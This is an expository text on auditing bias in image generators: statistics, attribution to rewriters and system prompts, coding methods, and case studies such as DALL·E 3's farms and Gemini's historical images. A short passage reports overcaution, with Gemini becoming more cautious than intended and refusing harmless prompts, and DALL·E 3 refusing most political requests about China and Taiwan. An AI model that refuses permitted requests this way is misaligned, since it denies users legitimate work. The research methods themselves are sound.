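The simplest protection against selection is to form a hypothesis with one set of pictures and test it on another, as in the last step of Salvaggio's method. Before generating the second set, the researcher writes down the attribute, the prompts, the baseline, the number of pictures and the result that would count against the hypothesis. A dated public file is enough for this. The researcher then generates the new pictures, counts all of them and publishes the result whatever it is. The report can still include the first set as the source of the hypothesis.

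The number of pictures for the second stage depends on the difference the researcher wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each prompt needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

pictures. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes about 90 pictures per prompt. Distinguishing 45% from 50% takes nearly 1,600, which explains why small differences between models so often fail to hold up. The rates should not simply be the ones seen while exploring, because selection will have exaggerated the difference. In IMPLICIT-Bench the lean shrank by three tenths, and that was after a systematic procedure, so it's prudent to plan for an effect well below the one that attracted attention.

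New seeds are enough for a claim about one exact prompt. A claim about how a model draws surgeons in general also needs new wordings, and it's better to spread the pictures across many of them. Suppose the true share of men varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 50%. A hundred pictures from one wording estimate that average with a standard error of about 11 points, mostly because of the choice of wording. Splitting the hundred pictures evenly across five wordings reduces the standard error to about 7 points, and splitting them across 20 reduces it to between 5 and 6.

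Both stages should use the same dated version of the model. For commercial systems, this means running the second stage soon after the first. If the company replaces the model in between, the new pictures test whether the finding carries over to the successor. A negative result could then mean either that the original pattern was due to chance or that the new model lacks it.

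## Which part of the system an association comes from

A frequency that recurs in a second set of pictures is a property of the whole system. An association between dairy farms and meadows, for example, may come from the image model, but it could equally come from a language model that rewrites prompts, a filter, or a rule that a company added after complaints. To find out which, researchers change one component and keep the others the same.

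Prompt rewriting shows why this is necessary. Suppose a rewriter turns the user's prompt u into the text r with probability q(r | u). The share of the system's pictures with an attribute A is then

Σ_r q(r | u) × p(A | r)

where p(A | r) belongs to the image model. If every rewritten text mentions grazing cows, and the image model draws what the text mentions, the sum is close to 1. It would be close to 1 even if the image model never drew a meadow when given the user's own words. Counting more of the system's pictures does not help, because the image model's own default, p(A | u), has dropped out of the sum.

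### The livestock study

Sheng and colleagues switched off DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting for part of their experiment. Their 48 prompts combined two kinds of farm (dairy and pig), three wordings, four locations (no country, or one of three) and two conditions (with and without rewriting). They generated 100 pictures for each prompt through separate requests. GPT-4o sorted the pictures into outdoor, indoor and unclear, and Sheng checked every label and corrected 4.8% of them.

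With prompt rewriting on, "A dairy farm" gave cows on pasture in 100% of the pictures, and "A pig farm" gave pigs outdoors in 99%. One rewritten prompt began with "a vast field of lush, green grass under a clear blue sky". Adding the word "typical" changed nothing. Asking for the reality of what most farms look like still gave pasture in 94% of the dairy pictures and outdoor scenes in 91% of the pig pictures. *Guest speaker Sky Sheng*, a newsletter post about a talk on the study, reproduces one rewritten version of that request for dairy farms, which describes Holstein cows on green grass and a red barn.

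To keep DALL·E 3 from rewriting the prompts, the researchers added a sentence from OpenAI's documentation containing the instruction "just use it AS-IS". DALL·E 3 then left the short prompt unchanged for all the dairy farms and 99% of the pig farms. This time, 60% of the dairy pictures and 96% of the pig pictures showed animals housed only indoors, with feed barriers, metal railings and concrete floors. The dairy figure is, if anything, too low, because a picture with even one cow on grass was counted as pasture.

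For the "typical" prompts, the text that DALL·E 3 returned was just "A typical dairy farm" or "A typical pig farm". The inhibiting sentence, whose talk of testing a tool might have made the pictures plainer or more industrial, therefore apparently stopped at the rewriter and never reached the image model. This assumes that OpenAI's system correctly reported what it passed on. A harder problem is that OpenAI had trained DALL·E 3 mainly on long captions written by another model. Such a short prompt is unusual input for it, and it may draw something different for a longer prompt that also doesn't mention housing. A long prompt that described the weather, the breed and the time of day, but not where the animals are, would have tested this, but nobody can run that test now that DALL·E 3 has left the API.

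The sentence did not stop the system from rewriting the requests for realism, though the rewrites were shorter, and 77% of the dairy pictures still showed pasture. The study therefore doesn't show whether the image model alone would have followed such a request.

An image model can also add green pasture without a rewriter. In a pilot with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no rewriter and receives the inhibiting sentence as ordinary text, GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures for "a typical dairy farm" were full of green pasture both with and without that sentence. The pilot had only ten pictures per prompt, most of them close-ups of a few animals. The conclusion that the pasture came from the rewriter holds for DALL·E 3, but researchers have to test it separately for every other system.

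### Whether the image model knew about farming

Sheng and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 3's image model shows awareness of how modern farms work and that the rewriting hides it. Their results by country allow a test of this. With the rewriting inhibited, they found:

| Farm and attribute | "A … farm in [country]" | "A typical … farm in [country]" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dairy, pasture | 4% | 10% | under 3% |
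| German dairy, pasture | 6% | 15% | 50% in 2012, projected 5% for 2025 |
| New Zealand dairy, pasture | 29% | 57% | 99% |
| US pigs, indoors only | 95% | 89% | 98–99% |
| Spanish pigs, indoors only | 84% | 75% | 94.9% |
| Australian pigs, indoors only | 76% | 65% | about 90% |

The pictures put the three countries in the right order for both animals. Guessing would do this for one animal one time in six and for both one time in 36, so the country names probably do carry some information about farming. But the percentages can be far off. Nearly all New Zealand's dairy cows graze, yet the image model put them on pasture in only 29% of pictures, an error of 70 points. The rewritten prompts, which gave pasture at least 90% of the time in every country, were much closer for New Zealand. If the image model had learned the actual rates, its pictures would have been accurate for New Zealand as well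 as for the United States.

The effect of the word "typical" is also hard to explain by knowledge. The word shifted the pictures towards pasture and mud in all six rows of the table and in both comparisons without a country. If it had no effect, eight shifts in the same direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For New Zealand, it nearly doubled the share of pasture, though the facts about New Zealand stayed the same.

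The captions in the training data may be a simpler explanation. People who photograph a milking barn for a trade magazine have reason to write "dairy farm" under it, while people who photograph cows in a meadow are more likely to write "cows in a meadow". The phrase "dairy farm" would then be associated with barns whatever the country, and adding "New Zealand" to the prompt would make the image somewhat greener, which is roughly the pattern in the table. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published DALL·E 3's training data.

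### Rewritten prompts on other image models

In the livestock study, the same company controlled the rewriter and the image model, and either could have changed without notice. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the rewritten prompts to image models that anyone can download. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as a living room or a lawyer, and sent them to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5, along with versions of each prompt for 31 combinations of language and place. All three systems returned the rewritten text through their APIs, though not on their websites.

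The rewritten prompts alone account for much of what a viewer might attribute to the image model. Imagen rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and children of three other ethnicities having a picnic. For "an opposition politician in Australia", it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. Across the whole set, the rewriting added snow and birches to prompts that mentioned Finland, even when they were about advertising or politics, and pyramids and pharaohs to prompts that mentioned Egypt.

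Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2, keeping all other settings the same. They used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, plus the prompts that named no place. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. With the rewritten prompts, words for kangaroos and the outback became characteristic of the descriptions for Australia, and words for pubs and cobblestones of those for the United Kingdom. For each image model, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common and only one or two became rarer. Since the image model was the same in both conditions, the rewritten text must have caused the difference.

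India was a partial exception. Both image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry when given the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal, so these clichés can be traced fairly precisely to one component or the other.

The experiment shows how the rewritten prompts affect SDXL and Flux, which are stand-ins for an image model that OpenAI has never released. The prompts were rewritten by GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model that the researchers chose because it was cheap, and ChatGPT may rewrite prompts differently. Rewriting also explains only part of what appears in the commercial systems' pictures. Only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished descriptions of a place's pictures had already distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image models or from the program that described the pictures.

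### Words added to DALL·E 2 prompts

In 2022, users could not read the rewritten prompts and had to infer them from the pictures. On 18 July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique for making pictures of people more diverse. OpenAI wrote that it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. It reported that users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not say how the technique worked. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) points out that a user could only assume that OpenAI had improved its sampling or changed what the image model had learned.

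On the same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to the end of some prompts, where they completed the sentence. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, ran similar tests. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), "a person holding a sign that says" produced a picture of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", and a version of the prompt asking for pixel art produced one of a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

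The inference was good because DALL·E 2 so rarely produced real words that a legible one had probably been in the prompt. "BLACK" could still have come from photographs of protests, where people hold such signs, but few protesters carry a sign that reads only "FEMALE". OpenAI's announcement also suggested a control. If the company added words only when a prompt left out race and gender, "a white man holding a sign that says" should never produce a sign with those words.

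A spokesperson soon confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, the AI ethics researcher Casey Fiesler called the added words a "band-aid" and said the bias was still inside DALL·E.

The trick probably works less well now. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt is likely to complete the unfinished sentence with something sensible to put on a sign, and it will put its other additions elsewhere in the text.

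### Gemini's historical pictures

A year and a half later, Google's attempt to show a range of people caused a scandal. Three weeks after Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app, users were sharing images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and complaining that the app refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery*, 2024). Google paused the feature on 22 February 2024 (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

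A day later, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had wanted people who asked for football players or someone walking a dog to see more than one ethnicity, Michigan Public reports. Raghavan named two faults, which The Decoder (2024) quotes. The tuning meant to produce this range "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than intended, so it mistook harmless prompts for sensitive ones.

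On this account, a picture of a Black Viking was not evidence that the image model had learned to associate Vikings with Black people. The picture resulted from an intervention against a different association. OpenAI's rule for DALL·E 2 could have had the same effect, because neither "a Viking" nor "a CEO" states a race, although history largely settles a Viking's race but not a CEO's.

Raghavan's explanation makes the purpose of the intervention clearer than its place in the system. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model or of the language model that handled the requests, or changes to the language model's instructions. The pictures would look much the same in each case. Sending the same request straight to Imagen 2, the image model behind the app, would have helped distinguish these possibilities. The Vikings would have changed if the language model had been adding words,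 and stayed the same if Google had retrained Imagen 2 itself.

### Refusals

The refusals in the Gemini case could also have come from any of several components. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists at least three that can refuse in ChatGPT: the language model may decline to write a prompt, a classifier may flag the user's message, or the message may match a blocklist. A user who sees only the refusal can't tell which one produced it.

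Refusals can also be far more common for some subjects than for others. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the requests about politics in China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking places. Imagen refused none of the same prompts, so this difference came from OpenAI's system, not the subject.

### Instructions inside open models

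Downloading an image model gives a researcher control over prompt rewriting, but some open models have a similar layer built in. In Qwen-Image and SANA, a language model converts the prompt into numbers that guide image generation. The developers put a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's words to tell the language model how to interpret and enrich the request. This produces no rewritten text, so even a researcher who inspected every prompt would miss the instruction's influence.

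*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models of this type with four that use older text encoders, generating ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts. The models with a language model inside produced less varied pictures of people, measured by how far the pictures departed from an even mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and appearances. The two groups also differ in size, training data and developers, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the language model caused the difference.

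Removing the system prompt from a single model is a fairer test, since everything else stays the same. When Park and colleagues did this, the numbers that represent a neutral prompt such as "A botanist" moved away from those for "male" and "female". They also had the language model turn its representation back into words. These words often specified a gender the user had not mentioned, but did so much less often once the system prompt was removed.

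The effect on the pictures seems to be smaller. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the average similarity between Qwen-Image's pictures fell only from 0.895 to 0.882 for the plain occupation prompts, and rose slightly for the longest prompts. The decoded words and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes in 64% of cases, but much of that agreement could be chance. If both independently showed men 70% of the time, they would agree on gender in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). The system prompt therefore accounts for some of the similarity between Qwen-Image's pictures, but most of it has other sources.

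### The dispute over amplification

Even with the surrounding layers removed, the image model's output may not match its training data. Salvaggio could check a guess about StyleGAN2 by opening the dataset, but the result of comparing a model with its data depends heavily on which part of the data one picks.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the link between occupations and gender in LAION. They took 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures for each combination. For the training data, they sampled 500 captions that named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

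|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. The training share is 25 points from an even split and the generated share is 40 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts, so it appeared to make the imbalance in its data considerably worse.

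The trouble is that people don't write captions the way researchers write prompts. About 60% of the captions stated a gender, and they did so most often when it was the unexpected one: 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that mentioned gender, but only 30% of the pictures of male mechanics did. A prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles the captions without such a word, and the pictures that go with those captions show fewer women. When Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike, the amplification shrank:

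| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

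The 2.05 is the better estimate of how closely the model follows its training data when a caption doesn't specify a gender. The 0.68 is less impressive because most of the captions behind it did specify one, and the model drew the specified gender 98% of the time.

The remainder in the fourth row is 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and the paper does not explain the difference. The text encoder, CLIP, might contribute to it, but OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so the researchers could not isolate CLIP's contribution.

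Using captions as prompts may remove some real amplification along with the mismatch, because guidance can exaggerate a vague prompt more than a set of detailed captions with the same average. In the earlier illustration, guidance squares the relative weights, so a single prompt that gives 74% men without guidance gives 89% with it. Ten captions also average 74% if eight suggest a man and give 90% men, while two suggest a woman and give 10%. Guidance raises their average only to about 79%, because each caption already gave mostly one gender.

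Part of the dispute is over the baseline. Bianchi and colleagues, whose title says that image generation amplifies stereotypes, compared generated pictures with the real world, while Seshadri and colleagues compared them with the training data, LAION. A model can copy its data faithfully and still exaggerate the imbalance in an actual profession. Someone who types "an engineer" and gets nine men in ten pictures sees the same pictures whether or not researchers match the captions, but the matching affects what a developer should do about them. If the model mostly reproduces the images paired with short captions, then rewriting the captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, is a more promising remedy than changing how the model learns.

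An association can also come from how the training data was selected. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that OpenAI compared models trained on the filtered and the original data, which allowed it to attribute the drop in pictures of women to its filter. Such a comparison is the clearest kind of evidence that a filter caused a skew, but only a company that can afford to train the model twice can produce it.

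### How often a relation occurs in the training data

The frequency of a scene in the training data may also determine whether a model can draw it at all. Early image models would draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut, and a common explanation was that they defaulted to the kinds of scenes in their training data. Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. They searched about 1.3 billion LAION captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog, chase, ball", and chose 769 that could be drawn. The model made one picture of each, and five people rated how well it matched the prompt. Lovering and Pavlick then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

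Among relations whose reverse never occurred in the data, each tenfold increase in how often the relation occurred raised the rating by 0.31, with the frequencies of the individual words held constant. Of the 26 prompts in this group with more than a hundred occurrences, 18 gave a successful picture.

The evidence that a common relation makes its reverse harder to generate is weaker. The frequency of the reverse made no significant difference when the requested relation never occurred in the data, or when it occurred but was the rarer of the two, as in the astronaut example. It had a clear harmful effect only when the requested relation was the more common one. Lovering and Pavlick accept that their data don't strongly support the usual explanation. Horses riding astronauts may fail because such pictures are rare and horses seldom ride anything, more than because the reverse is common.

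The model's failure to produce Alenichev's Black doctors with white children may come only from a shortage of pictures of that scene, or from that shortage combined with an abundance of pictures of the colonial scene, in which white doctors treat Black children. Testing the model on a Black chess teacher with white pupils would separate the two explanations only if that scene were as rare in the training data as Black doctors with white children.

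Frequency is still only correlated with the ratings. Common relations also tend to be easy to photograph and easy to recognise, and either could raise the ratings. The counts are also rough. The software had extracted a relation from each of 100 sampled captions, but should not have done so for 36 of them. Establishing whether frequency itself raises the ratings would require training two models, one with the captions for a particular relation and one without them.

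More recent results suggest that what models can draw no longer matches what they draw by default. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the models containing a language model followed prompts better than the older ones but drew a narrower range of people. Qwen-Image had the strongest skew of the eight models. It also failed to draw the woman mover in IMPLICIT-Bench, although it should be able to draw a woman carrying a box.

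### Tests for each component

Most of these tests need access that companies don't give:

| Component | What to change while keeping the rest | On a closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and conversation | Repeat the prompt in a new chat with memory off | Possible |
| Prompt rewriting | Give the original and the rewritten text to the same image model | Partly possible, if the provider returns the rewritten text |
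| Request and picture filters | Switch each filter off | Impossible; one can only count refusals for matched prompts |
| Built-in system prompt | Remove it or replace it | Impossible |
| Guidance | Vary the scale with the same seeds | Impossible where the provider offers no such setting |
| Later tuning | Compare the model before and after | Impossible unless both versions are available |
| Training data | Count the relevant pictures, then retrain without them | Impossible |

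Researchers can see the rewritten prompt only if the provider chooses to return it. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but around March 2026 the company began returning an empty field instead. GPT Image 1.5, by contrast, let developers choose the language model that rewrote the prompt. With such an option, a researcher could keep the same image model and change the rewriter, which would separate their effects without examining the inside of either.

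These tests can't divide responsibility for an association between the parts of the system. Without rewriting, at most 40% of DALL·E 3's pictures of "A dairy farm" showed pasture, and with rewriting 100% did, but this doesn't make the rewriter responsible for 60% of the association. The rewritten text would have produced pasture nearly 100% of the time with almost any image model that follows prompts. If DALL·E 3's image model had drawn pasture 95% of the time by itself, the same rewriter would have added only 5 points. A report is therefore more informative if it gives both frequencies, not just the difference.

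## Turning pictures into measurements

Formal evaluation replaces an impression of many pictures with a count, which requires deciding how to classify each picture. Sheng and colleagues counted a dairy picture as pasture if it showed even one cow on grass. If they had required most of the herd to be outdoors, they might have reported a lower figure for the same pictures.

### Codebooks and agreement

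A codebook is a written set of rules for labelling. Under its rules for the attribute "the robot looks tired", coders might count drooping eyelids and a slumped posture, ignore a gloomy background, and choose "unclear" when the face is hidden. Two or more people label the same pictures separately. They should not see the prompts, because a coder who knows that a picture came from the prompt "a nurse" may be more likely to see a woman in it.

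Raw agreement between coders can be misleading when one label dominates, as it often does with generated pictures. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 faces "man" and 10 "woman", and agree on 88 faces. Coders who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

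A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two coders both chose "woman" for only four of the 16 faces that at least one of them had labelled that way.

Kappa doesn't reveal mistakes that both coders make, and software that does the labelling repeats its mistakes on every picture. If a program labels a share s of the women and a share f of the men as women, and the true share of women is p, the program will report

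s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 95% and f = 10%, a reported 28% corresponds to a true share of 21%. Generating more pictures would only make the 28% estimate more precise. To estimate s and f, researchers need people to label a random sample of the collection.

This correction assumes that each picture has a true label. A person in a photograph can say what gender or ethnicity they are, but an invented person has neither, only an appearance that viewers interpret. Abdel Magid and colleagues call such labels on synthetic images "inherently inaccurate" but use them because they reveal patterns in what a model draws. If six out of ten coders see a woman and four see a man, none of them is wrong, because the picture is ambiguous, and recording only the majority label loses that information.

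Skin tone can be hard to measure, even though pixels have definite colours. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale.

### How Stable Bias avoided identity labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, found a way to compare image generators without assigning a gender or ethnicity to any face. They put the identity words in the prompts instead. The systems they studied, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, are now of historical interest, but the method works on any generator:

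1. They combined 17 options for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" in the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". The 68 prompts gave 2,040 pictures.
2. A vision-language model converted each picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program used these to sort the pictures into 24 groups.
3. They generated portraits for 146 professions and assigned each one to the group it most resembled.

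The groups have no names, so Luccioni and colleagues describe each by the prompts that most often produced its members. The largest group contained 40.1% of the profession pictures. The most common gender words in its prompts were "person" and "man", and the most common ethnicity words were "Caucasian" and "White". The systems therefore drew an unspecified person much as they drew a white man.

They then ranked the professions by the percentage of American workers in each who were women. In the middle fifth, women were 47.1% of the workers. For these professions, 32.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures fell into groups in which "woman" was a leading prompt word, compared with 23.1% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 6.0% of DALL·E 2's.

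These percentages measure how many pictures fall into "woman" groups, which is not quite the share that show women. Suppose a system gives people long hair and make-up whenever the prompt says "woman". A picture of a short-haired female welder might then fall into a group made up of "man" prompts. A low percentage can therefore mean that the system drew few women, or that the women it drew did not look like its usual response to the word. The method also still relies on labels, because researchers decide which groups count as "woman" groups, and some of those consisted mainly of pictures for "non-binary person".

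As a cross-check, Luccioni and colleagues had one program write captions for the pictures and another give the single word that best described the person's appearance. Nearly 98% of the captions contained a gendered word, compared with 46% of the one-word answers. Fewer than 1% of the captions used the word "person", and none used "non-binary". The captioner's output therefore partly reflects how people write captions. About 30% of the gendered descriptions from each program were of women.

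Another way to avoid labels is to measure how similar whole pictures are. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) generated sets of three pictures from the same seed, with prompts that differed only in the word "person", "man" or "woman". In all three versions of Stable Diffusion, the "person" picture was on average more similar to the "man" picture than to the "woman" picture. The difference was consistent but small, for example 0.576 against 0.543 on one measure for version 1.4. The gender word also changed objects that the prompt had not specified, such as the musical instrument somebody was playing. Wu and colleagues point out that some of these differences are harmless, and their measurements do not separate those from the rest.

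### Counting concepts

A similarity score shows that two sets of pictures differ, but not how. Concept2Concept, the method that Abdel Magid and colleagues used in their study of joggers and runners, describes the difference in words. The frequency P(c) of a concept c is again the share of pictures in which the object detector finds it, but the pictures can come from a sample of prompts. The detector also marks where each concept appears. P(c, c′) is the share of pictures that contain both c and c′. Dividing P(c, c′) by P(c) × P(c′) gives the lift, which is 1 if the two concepts occur together as often as they would by chance.

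Take two invented prompts with 100 pictures each:

| | "Repairing a bicycle" | "Riding a bicycle" | Both prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Helmet | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Man and helmet | 8% | 40% | 24% |
| Lift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Men appear 30 percentage points more often in the repairing pictures than in the riding pictures. Within each prompt, men wear helmets exactly as often as everybody else. Pooling the prompts gives a lift of 0.82, which seems to show that men are less likely to get helmets, but this comes entirely from combining a prompt that has many men and few helmets with one that has fewer men and many helmets. It is therefore safest to interpret co-occurrences one prompt at a time.

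Concept2Concept also measures how stable a concept is by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency across prompts by its average frequency. In the example, this gives 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23 for men and 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78 for helmets. A low value suggests that the concept appears by default whatever the prompt, while a high value suggests that particular words trigger it.

In one case study, Abdel Magid and colleagues examined a set of synthetic training pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The set had 100 pictures for each of the thousand object classes in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, all generated from the prompt "a photo of [class], realistic, high quality". The detector reported dreadlocks together with "beanie", "mask" and "ski", so the researchers looked at the pictures for "ski" and "ski mask". These showed people with particular skin tones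 and hairstyles instead of skis. For "turnstile", the model drew a band called Turnstile instead of a gate, and for "redbone", a breed of hound, it drew people.

Abdel Magid and colleagues treat the ski masks as a problem of fairness as well as of following the prompt. But a well-known American rapper with dreadlocks performs as Ski Mask the Slump God, so the mistake may be the same as with the band. The concept counts do not distinguish between these explanations. Prompting the same model with "a skier wearing a ski mask" would help, since the extra word points away from the rapper.

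The counts also depend on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on roughly 3,000 pictures and got clearly different lists of concepts. They preferred Florence-2, partly because it listed the largest number of different concepts, although a longer list can also include more mistakes. A detector with a fixed vocabulary cannot identify anything outside that vocabulary.

Details of the method can change the measurement considerably. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reported 31.6% women in pictures of professions, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found 19.6% when they tried to reproduce the result. They suspect that the prompt template caused the difference, because many pictures contained no detectable person. A program that has to answer "What is this person's gender?" may still give an answer when the picture shows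 no one.

Even a perfect detector would miss whatever its labels don't express. In *CUPID*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2024) asked a model for many pictures of a living room with a green couch, and found that it sometimes made the carpet green instead. A list of concepts would be "couch, carpet" either way. Zhao and colleagues compare numerical descriptions of each object and plot similar ones close together, so a user can find unusual carpets without having a word for them, though someone still has to look at the carpets and say what is unusual.

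### Four words for a person

Balestri's audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 applies this kind of counting to commercial systems. It used four near-synonyms, each followed by "photorealistic", and 400 pictures per prompt and system. A face-analysis program called DeepFace estimated gender, race and age, and a separate procedure measured skin tone on the Monk scale, where 1 is the lightest and 10 the darkest:

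| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Mean skin tone, GPT | Mean skin tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

DeepFace classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It classified none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black or Asian, so the true rate of each label was probably below 0.2%. The average apparent age was 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini.

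Each of GPT's four prompts produced 400 pictures, so sampling error cannot explain the differences between them. GPT has no single default here, though Balestri concludes that neutral prompts probe a model's defaults rather than act as neutral instructions. GPT's overall figure of 70.6% men averages the four wordings, and leaving out the "someone" prompt would raise it to 85%. An estimate of what users see would have to weight each wording by how often people type it.

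Calling the prompts "neutral" also assumes that they reached the image model as written. Urman and colleagues found that GPT Image 1.5 rewrites prompts, so a language model may have changed "someone" to a woman before any image was generated. Balestri attributes the result to associations inside the image model, but this experiment could not isolate them. Calling a prompt neutral doesn't establish a baseline either. An even split is an obvious baseline for men and women, but for race, an even split across DeepFace's categories would differ greatly from the world's population, and both would differ from any one country's population.

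Balestri suggests that Gemini may depict so many women because Google overcorrected when trying to make its pictures more diverse. That is possible, but 96% of the people were white, so the attempt at diversity would have been very narrow.

The skin-tone results are harder to interpret. For "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was 5.14, around the middle of the scale, yet DeepFace classified nearly all the people in Gemini's images as white. Balestri corrected for coloured lighting but noticed that many of the women wore blush and warm make-up, which the procedure would record as darker skin.

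Balestri also reports that women had darker skin than men in both systems. The averages for the four prompts support this only for Gemini. In GPT, the prompt "someone" produced the largest share of women and the lightest average skin tone. Gemini drew mostly women and darker skin, and GPT mostly men and lighter skin, so pooling their images would associate women with darker skin even if neither system did, as with the men and the helmets. Comparing the average tone of women and men within each system and prompt would show whether either system makes this association.

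### Biases proposed by a language model

All these researchers either decided beforehand to look at gender, race or age, or used a detector to list objects. Some methods instead ask a language model what might be biased.

*OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) starts from a collection of real captions. For each caption, a language model proposes possible biases, each with a question and a set of possible answers, as the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. For a caption about a chef, it might propose the chef's age, with "young", "middle-aged" and "old" as the answers. The image generator draws the caption from several seeds, and a question-answering model answers the question for each picture. More uneven answers count as a more severe bias. D'Incà and colleagues report that the results agreed with human judgement and with methods that use fixed lists, and that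 the method found previously unstudied biases in Stable Diffusion.

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt. GPT-3 lists attributes that could be biased and writes counterfactual prompts for each, for example "a male philosopher" and "a female philosopher" for "a philosopher". The generator makes 48 pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model answers questions about them. For each concept in the answers, the method takes its frequencies in the original and in the counterfactual pictures. The similarity of the two sets is then

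(sum of the smaller frequencies) / (sum of the larger frequencies)

If beards have a frequency of 40 in one set and 10 in the other, and glasses have 30 in both, the similarity is (10 + 30) / (40 + 30) ≈ 0.57.

The bias score measures how unequal these similarities are. Suppose the original pictures have a similarity of 0.6 to the male set and 0.2 to the female set. Each is 0.2 away from the average of 0.4. The largest possible mean deviation for two sets is 0.5, so the score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

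Equal similarities give a score of zero, even if both are low. If every picture for "a philosopher" showed an old man, but GPT-3 had proposed only "a young philosopher" and "a middle-aged philosopher", both similarities might be 0.1. The score would then indicate no age bias, despite the image model's very strong default to old age.

This reflects a more general weakness of such methods, which look only for what a language model suggests. The model would readily suggest checking the gender of a doctor, but probably not whether the doctor is an elephant, or whether a Chinese landscape carries an imitation watermark. Abdel Magid and colleagues object that a fixed question closes the search again, because the answer can contain only what the question asked about.

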